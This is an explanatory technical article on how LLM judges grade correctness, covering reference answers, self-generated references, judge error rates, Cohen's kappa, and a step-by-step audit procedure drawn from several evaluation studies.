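# Grading what an LLM judge does not know: reference answers, retrieved evidence and code execution

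## What an LLM judge does and what it needs to know

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of a model called the candidate. The candidate is usually another model, but developers sometimes have a model grade its own answers. The judge's prompt contains a written instruction and the material to grade, usually a question and the candidate's answer. The judge returns a grade, often with a few sentences of explanation.

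Developers turned to LLM judges because both older ways of grading have serious gaps. People can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits as most acute when grading has to run continuously during a model's training or across a large public leaderboard. Ordinary programs are fast and consistent, but they work only where someone can specify in advance what counts as a right answer. The simplest programs compare strings of characters. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the candidate has written "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". A string comparison rejects both, while a language model can recognise them as the same answer. The same flexibility lets a judge grade an essay or a travel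 plan, for which nobody could list the right answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a judge can give reasons for its grade.

Simple programs still do much of the grading. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a symbolic matcher grades answers to mathematics problems, and the judge (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna) grades only those problems whose stored answer is a free-form description. On most search questions, a program first checks for an exact match, and the judge then rechecks the answers that didn't match.

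The grades have several uses. On a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, the candidate's score is its average grade. In best-of-n selection, the candidate writes several answers to one question and the judge picks the one to keep. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out that this depends on ranking answers to the same question. A judge that only gives high grades on easy questions and low grades on hard ones can look well aligned with human graders and still be of little help in choosing. Grades also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the candidate towards answers that earn high grades. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it. Developers also use judges to filter machine-written training data.

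Training often uses a reward model instead of a prompted judge. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a reward model learns from examples of preferred answers to output a number, usually without an explanation. Its training data fix its criteria, whereas a prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so the same model can grade many kinds of task. Either one can lack the fact that a grade depends on.

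### Single and pairwise grading

In single grading the judge grades one answer on its own. The grade may be a number, say from 1 to 10, or a plain verdict. A minimal prompt for a verdict on correctness looks like this:

```
Decide whether the answer to the question is correct.
Reply "correct" or "incorrect".

Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}
```

In pairwise grading the judge sees two answers to the same question and decides which is better or more correct:

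```
Decide which answer to the question is more correct.
Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Question: {question}
Answer A: {answer_a}
Answer B: {answer_b}
```

In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Single grading scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers and that absolute scores are likely to shift when someone changes the judge model. In pairwise grading, the judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. Their remedy is to run each pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Pairwise verdicts are also hard to interpret as judgments of correctness because they are relative. A verdict of "A" can mean that A is right or only that A is less wrong than B, and a tie can mean two right answers or two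 wrong ones.

Either prompt can also carry a reference answer, which is an answer that the judge takes as the standard to grade against. The prompt gains a line and the instruction changes. For single grading:

```
Decide whether the answer agrees with the reference answer.
Reply "correct" or "incorrect".

Question: {question}
Reference answer: {reference}
Answer: {answer}
```

And for pairwise grading:

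```
Compare both answers with the reference answer.
Decide which one agrees with it better.
Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Question: {question}
Reference answer: {reference}
Answer A: {answer_a}
Answer B: {answer_b}
```

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the single-grading case as $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$, where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference answer, $c$ the candidate answer and $v$ the verdict. The judge grades $c$ against $r$, so if $r$ is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will mark right answers wrong.

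### Style and correctness

Many judge prompts ask for a single score that covers both accuracy and writing quality, which take different knowledge to judge. The default prompt for single grading in Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge must combine them into one number. A template in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the same with helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Someone who sees a 4 out of 10 can't tell whether it reflects a false statement or a clumsy paragraph.

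Suppose a customer asks for the total of a bookshop bill, and the correct answer is $280. One candidate response sets out every step neatly but arrives at $295. Another gives only "$280". The first response has much better style, but it is wrong. An LLM judge can grade style using only the text in front of it and some sense of what readers like. It needs the right total to grade correctness, and neither total is marked as correct in the prompt.

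You et al. write a judge with a fixed context as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing to grade, $C$ is whatever material comes with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Anything the verdict depends on must be in $x$, in $C$, or in what the model learned in training. Some evidence may be in none of these places. The text may not record the state of the world outside it, such as whether a program ran or what a database now contains. The grade may also depend on a fact the judge never learned, such as the dose of a drug in the current prescribing information. A tool-using judge, which can call web search or a code interpreter before it grades, can fetch some of this evidence, but a judge with a fixed context cannot.

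### Solving, then comparing

A judge grades from memory when it has no reference, document or tool and relies only on what it learned in training. To grade correctness this way, it must work out the right answer and then compare the candidate's answer with it. In a prompt for mathematics and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to "independently solve the user question step-by-step first" and compare afterwards. Most prompts don't ask for this first step, and a judge may then skip it and grade the answer by how plausible it looks.

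An LLM judge might have to grade the answer "the FBI" to the question "Which agency did J. Edgar Hoover direct until his death in 1972?" A judge that grades from memory must recall that Hoover directed the FBI and then check that the candidate's answer matches. If it recalls the CIA instead, it will mark a correct answer wrong, even if it compares the two answers correctly. If the prompt includes "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as the reference answer, the judge no longer needs to know who Hoover was, only what FBI stands for.

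A calculation works the same way. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the bookshop bill is for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the candidate answers $295. Without a reference answer, the judge has to compute 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 and compare that with the candidate's answer. If the prompt includes the correct total, the judge only has to make the comparison.

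With a reference answer, the judge can compare answers instead of solving the question itself, an approach called answer matching. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using sets. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. Without a reference, the judge must decide whether the response $R$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}_Q$, which for many questions takes roughly the ability to answer them. With a reference answer $a$, it must decide whether $R$ and $a$ mean the same thing in the context of $Q$, which often only requires recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit. The judge prompt in *CorpusQA* (2026) includes the instruction to compare the two answers "without attempting to solve the original problem". Because judges tend to fail on questions they cannot answer themselves,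 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends references particularly for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

Whoever writes the reference answer still has to solve the problem. If the judge wrote it in an earlier call and nobody checked it, it is a self-generated reference, and any mistake the judge made while solving the problem becomes part of the standard it grades against.

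For some tasks, matching an answer to a reference is harder than checking the answer directly. Chandak and colleagues consider a question that asks for a graph, a network of points and links, in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. Many different graphs satisfy this, so a judge that accepted only graphs matching a single reference would reject most of the correct answers. Deciding whether two graphs have the same structure is also difficult. (The paper calls this problem NP-hard, which has not been proved, though no general polynomial-time method is known.) Measuring the shortest path in the candidate's graph is quick. Proofs are also hard to match, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common.

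### Two error rates and one measure of agreement

A judge of correctness can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate, which statisticians call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), like much of the work on correcting judges' scores, uses the true positive rate, which is one minus the false rejection rate.

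The two rates have different denominators, so a judge can inflate a weak candidate's benchmark score more than a strong one's. For example, a judge might accept every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones. If a strong candidate answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the judge gives it a score of 97. If a weak candidate answers 20 correctly, the judge also accepts 32 of its 80 wrong answers and gives it 52. The gap between the candidates shrinks from 75 points to 45.

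To measure either rate, someone must establish which answers are correct. People usually do this, and because they also make mistakes, researchers often report how much the judge agrees with human graders. Chandak and colleagues give two reasons why the raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide. If 70% of a candidate's answers are correct, a judge that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time but provides no information. And a judge that can grade only 60% of the answers, and tosses a coin for the rest, will reach 80% agreement.

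Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that two graders could achieve beyond chance, so kappa, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains it, is the proportion of that possible agreement which the graders actually reached. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

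To find $p_e$, imagine that each grader stops reading and tosses a weighted coin that comes up "correct" as often as that grader's real marks do. Say two graders agree on 80 of 100 answers and each marks 70 correct. The coins would both say "correct" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "wrong" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

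An agreement of 80% turns out to be about half of what was available beyond chance.

Kappa does not replace the two error rates, because it treats the graders as equals instead of taking one grader's marks as correct. If one of the graders in the example is a person whose marks count as the truth and the other is a judge, the totals imply that they agree on 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and that the judge rejects 10 correct answers and accepts 10 wrong ones. The judge's false rejection rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. The false acceptance rate should matter a good deal to anyone who plans to train a model on this judge's grades, and it can't be worked out from the 80% agreement or the kappa of 0.52.

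Some studies instead report Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement from the average of the two graders' shares of "correct" marks. Pi equals kappa when the shares are equal, as here, and is a little lower otherwise. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because they do not want a judge to gain from marking a different share of answers correct than the human graders do.

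### Which remedy for which question

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Models can grade free-form text, but their grades vary from run to run and need calibration against human grades. Human grading sets the standard but is slow and expensive. A single task may need several graders. For a coding task, tests can check whether the program works while a judge grades its readability against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It therefore makes sense to choose a remedy for each thing that needs a grade, as the table below does for the common kinds.

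| Kind of question | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Which agency did J. Edgar Hoover direct until 1972? | Try an exact match, then give the judge a reference answer |
| Checkable fact | A claim about a drug's approved dose in a long report | Retrieve documents and check the claim against them |
| Program | Write a function that sorts a list of dates | Run the program against tests |
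| Calculation | What does the bookshop bill come to? | Compute the result in code and compare |
| Countable requirement | Answer in fewer than 200 words | Count with a program |
| Matter of taste | Write an engaging post about a trip to Hawaii | Use a rubric and compare the judge's grades regularly with human ones |

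## Finding the questions a judge cannot grade from memory

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to 10 maths questions from MT-Bench, their benchmark for chat assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers of two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and judged each pair twice, once in each order, giving 20 verdicts. They counted a verdict as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to work through the problem first, and 3 times when given a reference answer.

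Twenty verdicts on ten questions are too few to establish an error rate, and newer models have overtaken GPT-4. The drop from 14 to 6 still matters. An instruction to solve the problem first adds no facts to the prompt, so in many of the failed cases GPT-4 must have been able to find the right answer but hadn't done so. Zheng and colleagues saw this in an elementary maths problem, which GPT-4 solved when asked separately but judged wrongly when it saw the candidates' answers. They concluded that those answers had misled it, and they saw a similar weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

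The judge may be misled because its prompt already contains a finished solution. If it checks that solution line by line instead of starting from the question, it can repeat the candidate's mistake. A wrong verdict can therefore come from a missing fact or from a misleading answer. Asking the judge the question without the candidate's answer will reveal the missing fact, but not the judge's tendency to be misled.

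### Judges that had sat the same exam

To find out whether a judge fails mainly on questions it can't answer, researchers need trustworthy grades for both the candidates' answers and the judge's own answers to the same questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected both for *No Free Labels*. The figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

Financial professionals wrote 80 two-turn conversations, 160 questions in total, and a reference answer with full working for each question. Each question and its answer took about an hour to create, clean and verify. In one question, a customer leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The answer must work out how the lease affects the customer's accounts for the first calendar year, which includes nine months of the lease. The total of $21,000 spread over two years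 is $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875. The customer has paid only $3,000 of that and must record the other $4,875 as owed. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rule could easily accept an answer that reports only the $3,000 in cash.

The researchers also added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Some of GPT-4's reference answers for those questions were wrong, so the researchers corrected them first.

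Six models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 34B and Gemma 2 2B) then answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three annotators marked each answer with access to the reference. They could look things up but not use a chatbot, and they marked an answer wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036 to be graded individually. From these, the researchers also built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

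Five of the six models then served as judges, because Gemma 2 2B could not keep to the output format. Each judge reasoned before giving a verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs. The judges compared each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. Every judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with the expert's reference.

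The judges had also been candidates, so the experts had already marked each judge's own answer to every question. This let the researchers split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered that question correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts for each group.

| Judge | Its own answer was | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, self-generated | Pairwise, human | Single, no reference | Single, self-generated | Single, human |
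|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
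| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

In single grading from memory, no judge reached a kappa above 0.18 on questions it had got wrong. Most of these values have margins of error between 0.05 and 0.14, so several are hard to distinguish from chance agreement. Such questions were common. The experts accepted 68.1% of GPT-4o's finance answers and 75% of its maths and reasoning answers, so it failed roughly 61 of the 200 questions. Phi-4 failed nearly half the finance questions, and the other three judges failed more than half.

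With an expert's reference, the same judges scored between 0.56 and 0.81 on the questions they had failed. The reference mattered more than the size of the judge. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference scored 0.54 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had failed. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 0.46 and 0.16 without a reference.

In the table, GPT-4o with a human reference surprisingly agreed better with the experts on questions it had failed (0.81) than on questions it had answered correctly (0.59). This is probably because kappa is sensitive to an uneven mix of labels. Most candidates get easy questions right, so chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. It is therefore safer to compare results along a row, where only the reference changes, than between the two rows for one judge.

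### Why a judge's own answer can help or harm

In pairwise grading, a self-generated reference raised kappa for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had answered incorrectly, it lowered kappa for four judges and left Phi-4's unchanged. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

If the judge's earlier answer was right, putting it in the prompt saves the judge from solving the problem again while looking at a plausible wrong solution, which is the situation in which GPT-4 made mistakes in 2023. If the earlier answer was wrong, a correct candidate disagrees with the "reference", and a candidate that made the same mistake agrees with it. Without a reference, the judge might have noticed that the correct candidate's working was sound.

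The results are less consistent with single grading. On answered questions, the self-generated reference helped three judges and slightly hurt two. On failed questions, it helped Llama and Qwen and slightly hurt the others. Most of these changes are within the margins of error. The experiment is a reason for caution about self-generated references on hard questions, but how much they hurt seems to depend on how the judge is asked to grade.

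A self-generated reference also worsens self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but they had too little data to tell whether this was bias. Krumdick and colleagues had expert marks for every answer, so they could compare error rates. Averaged over the judges, the false acceptance rate was higher for a judge's own answers than for other models' answers, whatever the reference. The gap was particularly large with no reference or a self-generated one, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a self-generated reference makes the bias worse than having no reference. If a judge's answer is wrong and also serves as the reference, the judge will be comparing the answer with itself and will find a match.

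Part of that gap would probably appear even in a judge that did not favour its own answers. The judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it failed, while some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it could answer, so it has a better chance of catching other models' errors. A human reference reduced both error rates and narrowed the gap, as one would expect if missing knowledge caused some of it.

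Krumdick and colleagues also graded against deliberately wrong and randomly chosen references, a comparison that bears on how to write and check a reference.

### How well answering predicts judging

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's score on a benchmark predicts how well it judges answers to the same questions. The test used 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. Each judge answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, then graded, one at a time, the answers that three other models had given to the same questions. The most useful part for studying correctness is MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, which gave each judge 1,400 questions to answer and 4,200 answers to grade.

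Across models, better answerers were usually better judges. Lin and colleagues split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself, as Krumdick and colleagues had done. On MMLU-Pro, the judges' F1 scores were between 86% and 91% on questions they had answered correctly and between 33% and 55% on the rest. F1 combines precision (the share of "correct" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts), and it rises when more of the answers are correct to begin with. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers are correct, but 46% if only 30% are. Because the questions a judge can answer tend to be ones that other models can answer too, a judge that never read the answers could produce a split much like the one in the study.

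Lin and colleagues saw this problem and further split the verdicts by whether the candidate's answer was correct. These are the ranges across the 11 judges on MMLU-Pro, converted into error rates.

| Error | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 25–54% | 49–70% |
| False rejection rate | 3–10% | 15–40% |

Judges make both errors more often on questions they failed, so their knowledge matters, but it gives little protection against accepting a wrong answer. In the first column, even the best judge accepted a quarter of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, and the worst accepted more than half. These judges reasoned step by step before giving their verdicts, so a general instruction to reason did not fix the weakness that Zheng and colleagues had noticed.

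To put one number on the link, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each graded answer, let $G$ be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly itself, $J$ be 1 if its verdict was right, and $A$ be 1 if the candidate's answer was correct. The correlation between $G$ and $J$ with the influence of $A$ removed is

$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

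Lin and colleagues measured the association between judging ability and answering ability for each of the 11 judges on three datasets. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability.

That conclusion goes too far, because a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can stay low even when one of them shifts an error rate by almost 30 points. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation is only 0.28, but the false acceptance rate was 40% on questions the model had answered correctly and 69% on questions it had failed. The low correlation does show that nobody can reliably predict a single verdict from whether the judge knew the answer. For deciding which questions need a reference, the error rates are more useful.

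When the researchers gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They recommend the method when no better reference is available, because a developer can then choose a judge by how accurately it answers the questions itself. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved F1 for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly, a threshold they expect to vary between datasets. This fits the pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues. A self-generated reference ties the verdict more closely to the judge's own answer, so average performance improves if the judge is usually right. However, the judge will also reject more correct answers on the questions it gets wrong, a risk that Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

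### A bias towards "correct"

The judges in the table above accepted wrong answers far more often than they rejected correct ones. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. A judge that lacks the knowledge to find a mistake seems to accept the answer by default.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges gave numerical ratings to answers to prompts from a sample of 5,000, one answer at a time and without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. The paper's explanation is that most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

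Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the same leniency on open-ended answers in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then had it grade with and without a reference answer, varying where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges gave credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in some settings. To check whether the reversals were improvements, the researchers compared a subset with human marks and found that the changes generally moved the judges towards the human verdict. Kranti and Vajjala advise anyone who plans to grade without references to grade a sample with references first and compare the verdicts.

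### What newer judges change

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models can answer far more questions. The best evidence on how well they judge correctness comes from JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of pairs of answers to questions from existing datasets, and the judge must pick the correct one, so guessing scores 50%. Krumdick and colleagues cite it as an early demonstration of poor judging. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran 350 of its pairs in both orders with models current in the autumn of 2026:

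| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning (one order only) | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 65.6% |

He also cites a score of 93.1% for GPT-6 from another group. Reasoning adds about 9 points for GPT-5.6 and 18 for the small Qwen model, though it gives neither model any new facts. Judges that answer without reasoning therefore lack less knowledge than their low scores suggest.

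References still help the weaker judges a great deal. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", cheap models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Without references, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. When given one short reference answer per question, written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about what GPT-5.6 scores as a judge with reasoning. The smallest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. GPT-5.6 did the hard part of the work by writing the references, which nobody checked before use.

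A reference may add little when a model can easily answer the questions itself. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models including Gemini and Claude marked answers to structured physics questions with and without a worked solution. Either way, their marks differed from human marks by about 4% to 12% of the marks available. If an audit shows that a judge can solve nearly all the questions in a set, grading from memory may be good enough for that set.

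A stronger model can't make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on claims that must agree with a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the document, which is lower than the 0.775 the worst judge scored with it.

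Newer models can answer more of the questions they judge, but it is unknown whether they also grade better on the ones they still can't answer. An overall accuracy of 94.7% leaves about 19 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs wrong, and Subramanian does not report how many of those involve questions that Opus 5.5 can't answer. No known study splits a 2026 model's verdicts by whether the model answered the question correctly itself. Anyone who relies on such a judge would have to measure this on their own questions.

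### Auditing a judge

The design of *No Free Labels* works as a practical test on a smaller scale.

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the set that the judge will grade. Have the judge answer them with no candidate answer in sight, using the same model and the same reasoning setting as for grading.
2. Mark the judge's answers against a standard that doesn't depend on the judge, such as an expert or a reference answer that someone has checked. A judge that marks its own work will pass the errors that the audit is meant to find.
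3. Split the questions into those the judge answered correctly and those it did not. Models vary from run to run, so it helps to ask each question several times and to count it as answered only if the judge is right nearly every time.
4. Collect answers from the candidates to both groups of questions and have people mark them. Each group needs correct and wrong answers, since a group without wrong answers can't reveal false acceptances.
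5. Run the judge on those answers with its real prompt, and compare its verdicts with the human marks separately for each group. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate as well as kappa, because the groups will usually differ in their share of correct answers.

When the questions have short answers, the first three steps take much less work than the rest, and they already show how much of the set is risky.

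Suppose a judge grades one answer to each of 100 questions. It can answer 80 of the questions itself, and it grades 76 of those (95%) correctly. Of the 20 it can't answer, it grades 12 (60%) correctly. Its overall accuracy is 88%, and a developer who saw only that figure might well use the judge, even though 8 of its 12 errors are on the 20 questions it can't answer. If half the answers in each group are correct, kappa is 0.90 on the questions it can answer and 0.20 on the others.

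The 88% also depends on the mix of questions. On a harder set, where the same judge can answer only half the questions, the figure falls to 77.5%. Benchmarks become harder in this way as developers replace the questions that every model now gets right. The problem is worse when the candidates are stronger than the judge, because strong candidates differ mostly on the hard questions, where this judge's verdicts are only slightly better than chance.

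If the audit shows that the judge grades badly only on the questions it failed to answer correctly, those questions need a reference answer, or evidence from a document or a program if they have no single correct answer. If the judge also grades badly on questions it can answer, missing knowledge is not the main problem. The developer should check that the judge works out its own answer before it reads the candidate's, and that reasoning is switched on. References help here too, as they did for every judge in *No Free Labels*. A judge that grades both groups well can grade from memory until the model, the prompt or the questions change.

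Accuracy estimates from small groups of questions are imprecise. With 12 right verdicts out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the example judge might be worse than chance on those questions or fairly good. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side takes about 90 verdicts. Using several candidates' answers to each question reaches that number faster, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. The judge's error rates from the audit can also be used to correct the candidates' scores.

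Two shortcuts might find the doubtful questions without human marks. The first is to use the judge's own confidence. Subramanian had two decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, judge every pair and send the pairs with the lowest confidence to Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, one of the models matched the accuracy of Opus by sending only 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the two models sent 41% and 60% of the pairs and still ended two to three points below Opus. Low confidence is a useful warning, but on questions of correctness it flags a large share of the pairs and still misses some errors.

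The other shortcut is a panel of judges, on the assumption that different models fail on different questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far ten judges made the same errors and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of them. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, with $n$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$, gives

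$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5,$$

which agrees with their estimate. The errors of the most accurate frontier judges overlapped even more, including those of judges from different companies. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong about a fact that all its members lack, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that the judges share.

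## Writing and checking reference answers

For each question that needs a reference after the audit, someone has to decide who will write it, whether it should include the working, and how to check it. Checking needs the most care, because one wrong reference can distort the grades of every candidate that answers the question.

### Who writes the reference

Having experts write everything is the most expensive option. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues had nine analysts at a financial services company write the finance questions and answers. The analysts kept the questions that were difficult, unambiguous and self-contained, and some of them then reviewed each answer. A reviewer who found a possible error proposed a new answer, which went through the same review. Each question and its answer took about an hour, so the whole set took the equivalent of four weeks of full-time work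 for one person.

A model can write reference answers for almost nothing. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, spent about $40 to have DeepSeek-V3 write 60,000 of them for a training experiment, though that didn't cover any checking. An expert who spent an hour on each answer would need about 30 years to write that many.

Experts can save time by verifying reference answers drafted by a model instead of writing their own. How much time they save depends on the question. Anyone can check the bookshop bill in seconds, but checking the telephone lease requires knowing the accounting rule and doing most of the work of solving the problem. The draft is also useful only if the model got the question right. An expert would still have to write or correct the references for the questions that GPT-4o failed in *No Free Labels*.

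### Final answer or full working

A reference that gives only the final answer is quick to write, and a program can often compare it with the candidate's answer. A reference with full working also lets the judge check the candidate's steps. It helps people verify the reference too, because mistakes are easier to find when the steps are written out.

The finance references show the steps as well as the final answer. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to mark an answer wrong if its steps disagreed with the reference, even if its final answer matched. The graders accepted small rounding differences and leaned towards "correct" when an answer only left out some detail.

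A judge that compares steps strictly can mark down a candidate that solves the problem by a different valid method. The reference writer should therefore note whether the question requires a particular method or accepts any valid one. If only the result counts, it may be simplest to show the judge only the result and keep the working on file for the people who check the references.

### Correctness matters more than authorship

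Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions to find out whether human references help because people wrote them or because they are correct. They used only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, about 139 of the 200, so that every question had a model-written reference that experts had already marked as correct. People wrote the subtly wrong references by editing the expert's answer to reach a different result in the same style. The random references came from other questions. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human graders across all five judges.

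| Reference in the prompt | Kappa | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 | ±0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 | ±0.07 |
| Random | 0.50 | ±0.08 |
| None | 0.46 | ±0.08 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 | ±0.06 |

Verified GPT-4o references gave roughly two thirds of the improvement that expert references gave. On questions that a judge had itself answered incorrectly, they raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.52, close to the 0.57 reached with an expert's reference. The human graders saw the expert's reference and had instructions to treat it as correct, so their marks probably lean towards its wording and method. This may explain part of the remaining gap.

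Judges graded far worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none, because they rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. A random reference made no clear difference overall. A judge can easily notice that a reference about bond prices is irrelevant to a question about leases, but a reference with the right topic and style and one wrong step looks like a normal answer key, so that is the kind of error a reviewer most needs to catch.

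Krumdick and colleagues conclude that developers should at least verify their references, and that checking a model's answer is enough. The evidence for this comes from easier questions, since GPT-4o could answer all of them. They also warn that verified references written by a model may increase self-preference, but leave that question to later work. Until someone tests it, a sensible precaution is to use references written by a model that is neither the judge nor a candidate.

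### How often answer keys are wrong

Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's references for the 40 MT-Bench questions by hand and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. An inconsistent reference has the right final answer but invalid reasoning.

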